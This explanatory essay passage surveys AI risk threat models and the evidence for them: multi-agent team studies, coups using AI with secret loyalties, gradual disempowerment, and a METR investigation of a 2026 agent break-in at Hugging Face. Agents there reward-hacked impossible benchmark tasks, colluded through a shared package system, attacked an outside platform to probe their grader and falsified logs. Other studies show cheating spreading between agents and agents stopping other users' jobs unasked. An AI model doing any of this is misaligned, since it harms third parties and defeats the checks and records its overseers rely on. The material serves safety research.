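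*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* uses the comparison to argue that runaway self-improvement is unlikely. Organisations, including their computers, already have goals and a great deal of power to achieve them, so they meet the usual conditions for it. But as Yudkowsky's article notes, corporate intelligence consists almost entirely of people, and a company can't change how their minds work. When it tries to improve itself, it tends to produce bureaucracy instead. This explains why past organisations didn't improve themselves out of control, but AI developers are now in a different position because their models help build the next ones.

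Hiring more people also doesn't make any of them think faster. Large companies often take months to change course, which gives governments time to react. AI agents are already clearly faster, and the one at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds. Regulators could slow agents down for some kinds of action, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sudden fall in prices. A company or country that accepted such delays alone might lose business to one that didn't.

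### Rivals

Every large corporation is constrained by other corporations, governments, trading partners and the public, all of which think at about the same speed and many of which are at least as clever. AI systems face similar constraints for now, because several developers have systems of comparable ability and governments can still shut down a data centre. These constraints could fail if one system got far enough ahead, or if AI systems cooperated with one another against people. In Arbital's example of the first case, a developer has a two-month lead when its AI starts improving itself at machine speed, and its nearest rival is soon too far behind to catch up.

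Cappelen and colleagues, replying to critics of their survival stories, consider how much protection rival AIs would offer. Suppose every superintelligent AI has a 50 percent chance of sharing human goals. If there is only one, humanity has a 50 percent chance of survival. If there are many and they bargain, about half will be on humanity's side, and humanity will survive with about half of the resources. Most people would prefer that outcome to an even chance of keeping everything or losing everything.

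Cappelen and colleagues point out that the systems might fight instead of bargaining, that the hostile ones might destroy humanity anyway, and that the safe ones might be weaker because safety measures limit their capabilities. The model also depends on the systems turning out well or badly independently of one another, which is doubtful if developers train them in similar ways, as Amodei says they do.

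Grace's objection succeeds against the short version of the argument. Great ability and imperfect goals aren't enough to cause a catastrophe, since corporations have both. But the objection gives little reason to expect the restraints on corporations to apply to AI. AI systems already act faster than companies and can do many things without a person's cooperation, though they still have rivals and coordinate poorly.

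### Governments as the better comparison

Governments are more powerful than corporations and have killed on a far larger scale. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people around 1960. It got so bad partly because local officials reported inflated harvests to please their superiors, and the state then took grain based on those reports. Officials could make the famine worse this way without any of them wanting people to starve. Governments have also built nuclear arsenals that could devastate civilisation, and false alarms have brought them close to using these weapons.

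Companies may have a relatively good record in large part because governments restrain them, for example by not allowing them to own nuclear weapons. An AI system that nobody could overrule would be more like a government. The history of governments also weakens the argument that organisations are safe because they consist of people. Many soldiers and officials could have refused to take part in mass killings, but too few did.

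If Grace's argument were about governments, its conclusion would look much less absurd, though no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. The philosopher Rory Svarc, a critic of the survival stories, observes that states often have conflicting goals without destroying one another, and suggests that a state that wants power may still care a little about people elsewhere. Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic, but reply that peace between states depends partly on deterrence, which works only when each side can seriously hurt the other. Humanity might be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues also think that states do pose a serious extinction risk over thousands of years, the period they have in mind for AI.

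In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They do not claim that these systems are conscious or should have rights. They argue that lawmakers keep treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, and end up with conflicting rules. US authorities similarly treat Bitcoin as property for tax purposes and as a commodity when they regulate trading. To remedy this, the paper proposes checks and balances among the four actors. This avoids comparing AI with older technologies, but relies on a comparison with constitutional government. Checks and balances work partly because judges and legislators have their own reasons to resist a president, and AI systems might have no such reasons.

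### Organisations made of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test whether groups of AI agents fail in the same ways as human organisations. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running the same model. Ten were to write consulting proposals, based on cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies, and two were software tasks. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. Their consulting proposals scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points when the researchers excluded refusals.

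The transcripts show problems that are familiar from large offices. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole proposal. When agents objected, their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The result depends heavily on the model, though. The gap nearly closed with Opus 4.5 on the consulting tasks and one of the software tasks, and Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in the OpenAI models they tested.

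Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated the cause with five Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95 percent target, would bring the average cost to $1,445 even if everyone else were discharged.

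Either a single agent did the whole job, or a project manager divided it among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the models, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did, missing about 16 or 17 more of the 28 cases. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less for the other two models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to trade views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company couldn't have predicted its team's behavior by testing a single agent, or even by testing the team on a different job.

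Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix it when they did. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4. On the recommender task, the same adjustment removed only 16 percent of the gap, and even that could have been chance. The researchers observed these behaviours but didn't control them, so the sepsis result is suggestive but doesn't prove what caused the gap.

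Several remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, reviews of one another's work, and telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 points on average, and by 32 points when the project manager also wrote a safety specification for the team. On the recommender task, a safety lead alone made almost no difference, but the two together produced a gain of about 8 points.

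The agents in those teams all had the same task, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people who share something scarce. It used 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models in each. Either one agent served everyone, or each person had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The table shows how close two Claude models came to the best possible result in three of the settings.

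| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Urgent clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, a single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before reading the request.

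Larger teams also had more idle members. In the computing budget setting, 82 percent of GPT-5.6-sol agents did something in teams of four, compared with 25 percent in teams of 16. Some models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores, so an owner who looked only at the total might have rewarded it.

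Paliskara and colleagues found fixes, but each worked only in some settings. A team lead helped with the computing budget, but for group orders, letting only a lead check out worked no better than retrying. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of Opus 5's failed group orders, compared with 46 percent for a plain retry. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's teams to 95 percent, above the single agent.

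These experiments support part of the comparison with organisations. Human organisations also fail because each member sees only part of the problem and nobody takes responsibility for the whole, so the same causes seem to produce the same kind of failure. The experiments don't show whether AI teams are worse than human ones, because none of the three studies included human teams. They also provide little evidence about whether AI systems would try to take control from people. Agents that can't reliably complete simple tasks together, such as ordering dinner, are unlikely to overthrow a government, but agents can coordinate well on some tasks. OpenAI used many agents to produce its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and in July 2026 a group of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test.

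Some of the fixes were also very simple. A few extra instructions removed much of the buck-passing from some of these teams, whereas human organisations have always struggled with it. This helps companies that want their agents to catch their own mistakes, but it also means that internal division, which has helped to restrain corporations, may not restrain a group of badly motivated AI agents for long.

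## Threats from people and institutions that use AI

An AI system can help cause a catastrophe while doing what its owner wants. A company might release it too early to beat a rival, or a general might use it to overthrow a government. Plenty of people already want money and power, and these threat models depend on showing that AI would remove something that has so far kept them in check. They don't require an explanation of where a dangerous motive would come from, which was the hardest part of the argument about power-seeking machines.

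### Safety races between companies

Many people fear a race in which careful AI companies lose to careless ones. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such races are an old problem that governments know how to end. Their American examples include steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants, garment factories and early aviation.

These races happened because companies could save money on safety while other people bore most of the resulting harm, and customers couldn't tell a safe company from a dangerous one. Suppose a steamboat owner saves $10 a trip by skipping boiler inspections. Skipping them adds $30 of expected harm, but the owner bears only $3 of it. The owner gains $7 a trip and can cut fares, so rivals have to skip inspections too. If courts make owners pay for half of the harm, skipping inspections costs them $15 to save $10, and the race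 ends. Compulsory inspections or safety certificates can have the same effect.

The remedy was often slow or partial. Steamboat boilers were killing people by 1816, but Congress passed only a weak law in 1838 and didn't pass an effective one until 1852. Congress required federal meat inspection in 1906, within months of the publication of Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, but the law protected consumers and did little for the workers whose injuries Sinclair had described.

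Self-driving cars are a more recent success. Waymo expanded cautiously and has the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, which Narayanan and Kapoor think was a big part of why it fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax attitude to safety. Tesla was still facing lawsuits. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause commercial success here, which is plausible, although they compare only these four companies.

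Their example of failure is social media, where TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms and regulators were slow to act. Researchers still disagree about how much harm these algorithms do, let alone which company is responsible, whereas when a car hits someone, investigators can usually find out whether the car was at fault. Regulators have also had more than a century to develop safety standards for transport, and in the early decades of the car few people thought safety was the manufacturer's job.

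Regulation works best when investigators can trace harm to a company, the government can make that company pay or stop operating, and there is time to learn from early accidents. The most capable general-purpose AI models meet these conditions for some harms. It was clear that an AI agent had deleted PocketOS's database, though a court might have to divide the blame among several companies. It would be much harder to trace a gradual loss of trust in the news to a particular chatbot. A government can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

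The time available also looks shorter than it did. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, and they called the adoption rate a key measure to track. Companies have since given agents control of live databases and cloud accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor were also less concerned about races to develop models than about races to deploy them, but this distinction matters less once developers use unreleased models to build the next ones, because a dangerous model could then be in use before its release.

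Liability also has a limit, because a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a very large company might destroy civilisation along with itself, but see this as a reason to prevent companies from becoming that powerful. The historical record can't show whether regulation would work against disasters on that scale, because in each of their examples the country survived many accidents and then wrote better rules.

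### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for countries to race towards lax AI safety, because the accidents caused by a country's poor regulation will mostly happen in that country. They compare AI to nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no equivalent race for nuclear power, and fear of accidents led to a backlash that held the industry back in many places.

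The comparison works for an AI system that might run a hospital badly. It works less well for harms that cross borders, as the fallout from Chernobyl did in 1986 and as an engineered pathogen would. The essay also excludes military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. That is a reasonable limit for one essay, but it leaves a large gap, because a government can use the same AI model to process tax returns and plan a war, whereas it can't use a power station as a weapon.

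### Catastrophe by accumulation

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about harms that build up as people use AI for their own ends, such as inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. They think these harms are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks such harms could accumulate into an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is that an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes extinction or permanent decline. An accumulative risk is that a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

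Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Governments watch everyone, criminals attack infrastructure through household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. People who no longer trust the news or their governments can't organise a recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

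Small harms that accumulate over years can make a catastrophe much more likely, even if none of them looks existential on its own. Suppose recovery from a blackout fails only if emergency power, the payment system and public order all break down. If each has a 10 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, all three fail in one of every thousand blackouts. If years of smaller harms raise each chance to 50 percent, all three fail in one of every eight, which is 125 times as often.

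Much of the early part of the scenario has precedents. Governments in Greece and Poland have used spyware against opponents and critics, and failures already spread through power grids and financial markets. The evidence for a permanent collapse is much weaker. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19. The pandemic is better evidence that disruption spreads than that it becomes permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years.

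Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of advanced AI development to address decisive risks, and a network of regulators who share data across sectors to address accumulative ones. A regulator who looked only at banks or only at elections could miss how risks in the two combine.

### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow catastrophe that could happen without an attacker or a collapse. The economy could grow and crime could fall while people lost nearly all influence over their future.

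Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. They credit voting, strikes and boycotts in part, but think it may matter more that these institutions can't function without people. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. One that needs a motivated army has a reason to give potential soldiers political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders, and they sometimes refuse.

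Governments that depend less on their citizens tend to be less responsive to them. The best evidence comes from "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue. Their rulers can keep taxes low and use this income to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Citizens who pay little tax are also less involved in politics.

AI could make many more states like this. If AI systems did most of the work, governments would get most of their revenue by taxing AI profits. Automated police and soldiers wouldn't refuse orders out of sympathy for a crowd, and governments could use surveillance to stop protests before they started. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws that had become too complex for people to follow.

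Suppose a government collects 90 of every 100 units of revenue from its citizens' work, and repression would reduce this work by a fifth. Repression then costs the government 18 units. If only 10 units come from citizens' work, it costs 2. A ruler who valued freedom from opposition at 5 units would tolerate opposition in the first case and repress it in the second, with the same preferences in both.

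The economy depends on people in a similar way. For more than a century, about 60 percent of US national income has gone to workers, and consumer spending is now about 70 percent of the economy. Companies make what people want largely because people earn money and spend it. If AI systems replaced most workers, ordinary people would receive much less of the national income unless governments redistributed it on an unprecedented scale.

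Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could go unnoticed if, for example, people control 90 percent of an economy and their part grows by 3 percent a year, while a part run by AI systems for their own purposes grows by 20 percent.

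| Years from now | People's resources | AI systems' resources | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 121 | 62 | 66% |
| 20 | 163 | 383 | 30% |
| 30 | 218 | 2,374 | 8% |

After 30 years, people are more than twice as rich as at the start, but AI systems can outbid them for almost anything. If the two then competed for land and energy, people could become disempowered in absolute terms, not just relative to AI systems.

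People might notice and try to stop this, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that to be difficult because companies can spend their profits from AI on lobbying and advertising. Countries that hold back may also fall behind others. Some remedies create new problems. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

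### How much of this is history

History supports the claim that dependence on citizens restrains governments, but there are exceptions. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Democracies also pay pensions to people who will never work again, but pensioners have votes and working relatives, so this is weak evidence of how a country would treat its people if hardly anyone worked. Being needed also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Slave owners needed slaves, and China's government needed the peasants who starved in the Great Leap Forward. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that cruelty used to have a limit, because a state that destroyed too many of its people would eventually destroy itself.

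The later steps are forecasts. Machines have taken over many tasks since the industrial revolution without much reducing the share of income that goes to workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could replace human thinking in nearly every field, including in the new jobs that people would otherwise move into. They also have to assume that people lose their political power before using it to protect themselves and can never get it back.

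Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops they describe only make things worse. In practice, people react to a technology according to what they think it will do, and they can organise against it. Jedlička uses the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. The backlash against nuclear power is an example of people declining to do so.

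This is a fair criticism of the scenarios, although Kulveit's group discusses why resistance might fail. They also suggest that people may stop learning skills because they expect AI to make those skills worthless, a role for expectations that Jedlička overlooks. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would make the transition peaceful. The paper's "social singularity" is a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, which could arrive before the AI does.

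Resistance would probably work best early. A general strike is a powerful threat while the economy needs workers, but it would be much weaker once AI had replaced most of them. Whether people can stop the process therefore depends on whether they recognize it while they still have this leverage. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. If AI did far more of the work and governments still did what voters wanted, that would be evidence against the theory.

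Another objection is that obedient AI systems would help people defend their interests, for example by warning them about a harmful law. Kulveit's group agrees that AI delegates could help, but points out that society can drift away from people's interests even when every system follows its instructions. Each company's AI might do exactly what the company wants, including lobbying for rules that leave everyone else worse off.

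### Coups with fewer accomplices

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group, or even one person, deliberately uses AI to seize a state, whereas gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to intend the result. In a 2025 report on such coups, the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that one could happen even in an established democracy.

Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the government running, and most of the public to go along. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days.

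Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders to cooperate, and each has a 90 percent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 cooperate is about 12 percent. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of them, the chance rises to about 59 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because real commanders watch one another and often join whichever side seems to be winning. Still, each person the AI systems replace is one fewer who might refuse or warn someone.

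Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove this need for help. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are personally loyal to the head of state rather than to the law. The leader of an AI company could secretly train models to serve the leader, and military robots built on those models could pass security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it for weapons design, hacking and political strategy, gaining power until nobody could stop them.

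There is good historical evidence that people attempt coups and that coups can fail when people refuse to take part. Whether AI would change the outcome is a forecast, which differs for each of the three routes. Replacing soldiers requires robots or autonomous weapons good enough to hold a capital city, and an army willing to buy them without safeguards. Secret loyalties have some experimental support, because Anthropic researchers have trained models with hidden triggers that survived later safety training, but those models were far from able to plan a coup. Exclusive access requires a large lead over everyone else, or a government that lets a few officials control the best systems.

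The targets of a coup, such as courts, legislatures and rival companies, would also have AI and could use it to detect a plot. A would-be dictator in a democracy would still face armed forces divided among several commands. AI is most useful for defence when many groups have comparable systems, so the danger depends on both how capable AI is and how equally it is distributed.

Society could also try to give AI systems a soldier's ability to refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models not to help with coups, auditors to check models for secret loyalties, and governments to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. A well-designed AI guard might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript. But whoever controls the training can also train the AI to stop refusing, so people outside the developer would need some way to check whether it still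 refuses.

Solving misalignment wouldn't stop people from trying to seize power with AI, and it could make that threat worse because a plotter needs AI that obeys. If the AI didn't obey, the plotter might end up helping to put a misaligned system in charge after removing the people who could have restrained it. Making AI obedient to its owner reduces the danger from misalignment, but people then also need protection from the owner.

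### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Surveillance and weak courts are present harms, and they would also make a coup or a gradual loss of control easier. Even so, critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts from what AI is doing now. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a well-known example, a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today".

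AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, made a more detailed version of the complaint in September 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how longtermists rank them. Like Cremer and Kemp, they think longtermist calculations look neutral but are not. They say the calculations exclude the rights of people alive today, and that longtermists treat superintelligence as inevitable when people could choose not to build it.

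Loi and colleagues also think longtermists prefer risks with short causal chains that are easy to model. Human rights abuses could weaken a democracy, which might then fail to coordinate against an existential threat. They consider this route about as plausible as misalignment and say it receives far less attention from longtermists. They admit that showing longtermists have this bias would take empirical research. The route closely resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, so their criticism amounts to an argument for studying more routes to catastrophe.

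The evidence cited to show that resources go to work based on longtermist threat models includes $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research focused on alignment, and a fellowship that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped to lead the US Senate's work on AI policy. These examples show money and access, but not that work on present harms lost resources. If Open Philanthropy had not been interested in AI safety, it might have spent the money on malaria rather than on present harms from AI.

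Loi and colleagues add that worrying about extinction suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten their current business. Research grants don't threaten that business, but a pause in training new models would, and some people who fear extinction have demanded one.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the complaint in three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines and introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

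Reading about existential threats raised ratings of AI's ability to cause them by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than existential ones. In the first study, it raised ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points.

The second study had one contrary result. People who read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, although the difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so its result is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as 0.42 but is consistent with a small one.

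This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is suitably cautious, concluding only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" distract from present ones.

The experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do. They also can't show what happens when stories compete for space, because participants didn't have to choose between them. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so they can't cover two issues as easily as a person can worry about both. AlgorithmWatch's complaint is mostly about this competition for money and political attention, which a survey of the public doesn't measure. A better test would be to track research grants, committee hearings and new laws over several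 years, and check whether work on present harms shrank when attention to extinction grew.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction haven't produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. Concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If that is right, campaigners who want the public to demand controls on advanced AI may do better by talking about the harms AlgorithmWatch already wants them to discuss.

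## Building a threat model from incidents and experiments

Surveys can measure what people fear about AI, but not whether the danger is real. To find that out, researchers need records of what AI systems have done and a careful way of getting from those records to a larger harm. This takes five steps:

1. Observation: what happened, described separately from any explanation.
2. Mechanism: a proposed cause.
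3. Conditions: what has to be in place for it to happen again.
4. Larger scenario: a worse outcome that the same mechanism could produce, with every extra assumption written down.
5. Signs: findings, chosen in advance, that would confirm the scenario or count against it.

The company with the database agent only wanted to protect its data, so its forward model stopped at the third step. An argument about catastrophe needs all five steps. An alarming scenario often depends on something that nobody has observed, so an alarming incident may not be enough to support it. If no result could count against a threat model, it isn't really based on evidence, however many incidents its supporters cite.

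### Four kinds of evidence

The table ranks four kinds of evidence by how few assumptions it takes to get from each to a real harm.

| Kind of evidence | What it is best for | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Field incidents | Showing that a harm can happen | Treating a striking case as a common one |
| Randomised trials | Showing that AI made the difference | Applying the result to other people or newer models |
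| Usage data | Estimating how often something happens | Dividing by the wrong total, or missing cases |
| Staged tests | Exploring situations that haven't arisen yet | Mistaking behaviour in an artificial situation for behaviour in a real one |

How to rank the evidence depends partly on the question. Usage data is better than any number of incident reports for estimating a failure rate, although it is easy to choose the wrong denominator. After Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for similar cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe.

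That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts. All four happened because someone had connected a test to the internet by mistake, so a more useful figure is how often a model attacked something real when it had the chance, which could be far higher. The search also relied on one Claude model to recognise another's misconduct.

Staged tests come last because researchers choose the situation, often to provoke the behaviour they are looking for. They are still useful because developers can measure a failure and try to fix it before it happens to a customer. Anthropic describes its staged case studies, in which agents altered records or hid changes to code, as "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models". But developers can't conclude much from staged tests about how often such failures would happen in ordinary work.

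### Marginal risk and novices in the laboratory

Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. Evidence that a criminal used a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot made the crime possible. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some kind of attack, and 1 percent succeed with the help of a search engine. If AI raises the success rate to 1.5 percent, there will be 15 successful attacks instead of 10. AI will have added five, even if all 15 attackers used it. If AI also encourages another 1,000 people to try, and they succeed at the same rate, there will be 30 successful attacks, and AI will have added 20.

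The result also depends on the baseline. If every new model makes an attack 20 percent more likely to succeed than the last one, a developer who compares each model with its predecessor will always find a small marginal risk, even though after ten models the chance of success will be about six times what it was at the start.

Biological weapons are the misuse that worries many researchers most, and AI models do well on written biology tests. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models also help novices in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people to work with either AI models or the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together represent the practical skills needed to produce a virus.

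Only four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the whole workflow, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap, 69 percent success against 55 percent, could also have been chance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

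This is good evidence that AI models available in mid-2025 didn't turn many novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they added no risk. So few people finished that, on a rough calculation, the trial can't rule out AI nearly doubling the completion rate. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who may be better at choosing questions and spotting wrong answers. The models are now more than a year old. A trial with physical laboratory work takes months to run and analyse, so newer models will usually have replaced the ones tested by the time the results are out.

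### The break-in at Hugging Face

Researchers need a different kind of evidence for misalignment, because it concerns what an agent does without being asked. The largest known case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The fullest outside account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days.

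OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures skill at breaking into software. The agents should have been isolated from one another, but some of them discovered they could leave messages in a system they all used for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face and reached private data before the company locked them out on July 13. Around 95 percent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

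Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be exploited in the required way, though they didn't intend this. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they concluded that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI's setup had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

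The agents also worked on falsifying records of their own actions. METR found falsified entries, all of them small experiments, in about 7 percent of the transcripts. In the cases it examined, the agents' written reasons for tampering were always about fooling the automated grader, not people.

The break-in itself is beyond doubt, since Hugging Face, the target, also recorded it. The agents' motives are less certain because the evidence for them is text that the agents wrote as they worked. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes and often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered, and OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, most of them close to ones that METR had already published.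 OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but METR says that the report notes any redaction important to the conclusions.

### Why so many agents joined

Training could explain why individual agents cheated. Developers train agents by rewarding high scores, so an agent that can't earn a score honestly may look for another way, which researchers call reward hacking. But this doesn't fully explain why the agents worked together. Some ran experiments because the results might help the others, even though doing so would probably ruin their own chances of passing. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 percent quickly joined the attack, despite recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

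An OpenAI researcher suggested that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some settings, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. METR didn't investigate this. Another possibility is that seeing others cheat was enough.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that included one faulty test, so a correct program would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve. Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone, and 4 percent cheated when they could see only honest work. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that an automatic check had accepted the work, 94 percent cheated.

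Vaid then changed how the record described the same cheat. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Approval therefore makes copying more likely, but it can't be the whole explanation. A rejected cheat still shows the next agent a way to pass a test that no honest program can pass.

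In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled as accepted, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This resembles the message board, where agents could see what others were doing but no official check had approved it. Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating if they came early. When agents could see one cheater, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But after an automatic check had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

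The experiments support the idea that agents learn misconduct from one another, but they don't prove that this happened in July. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and about 80 percent of the agents were copies of the same OpenAI model. The effect also isn't universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI one, so the ranking of developers may depend on the task.

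### When it could happen again

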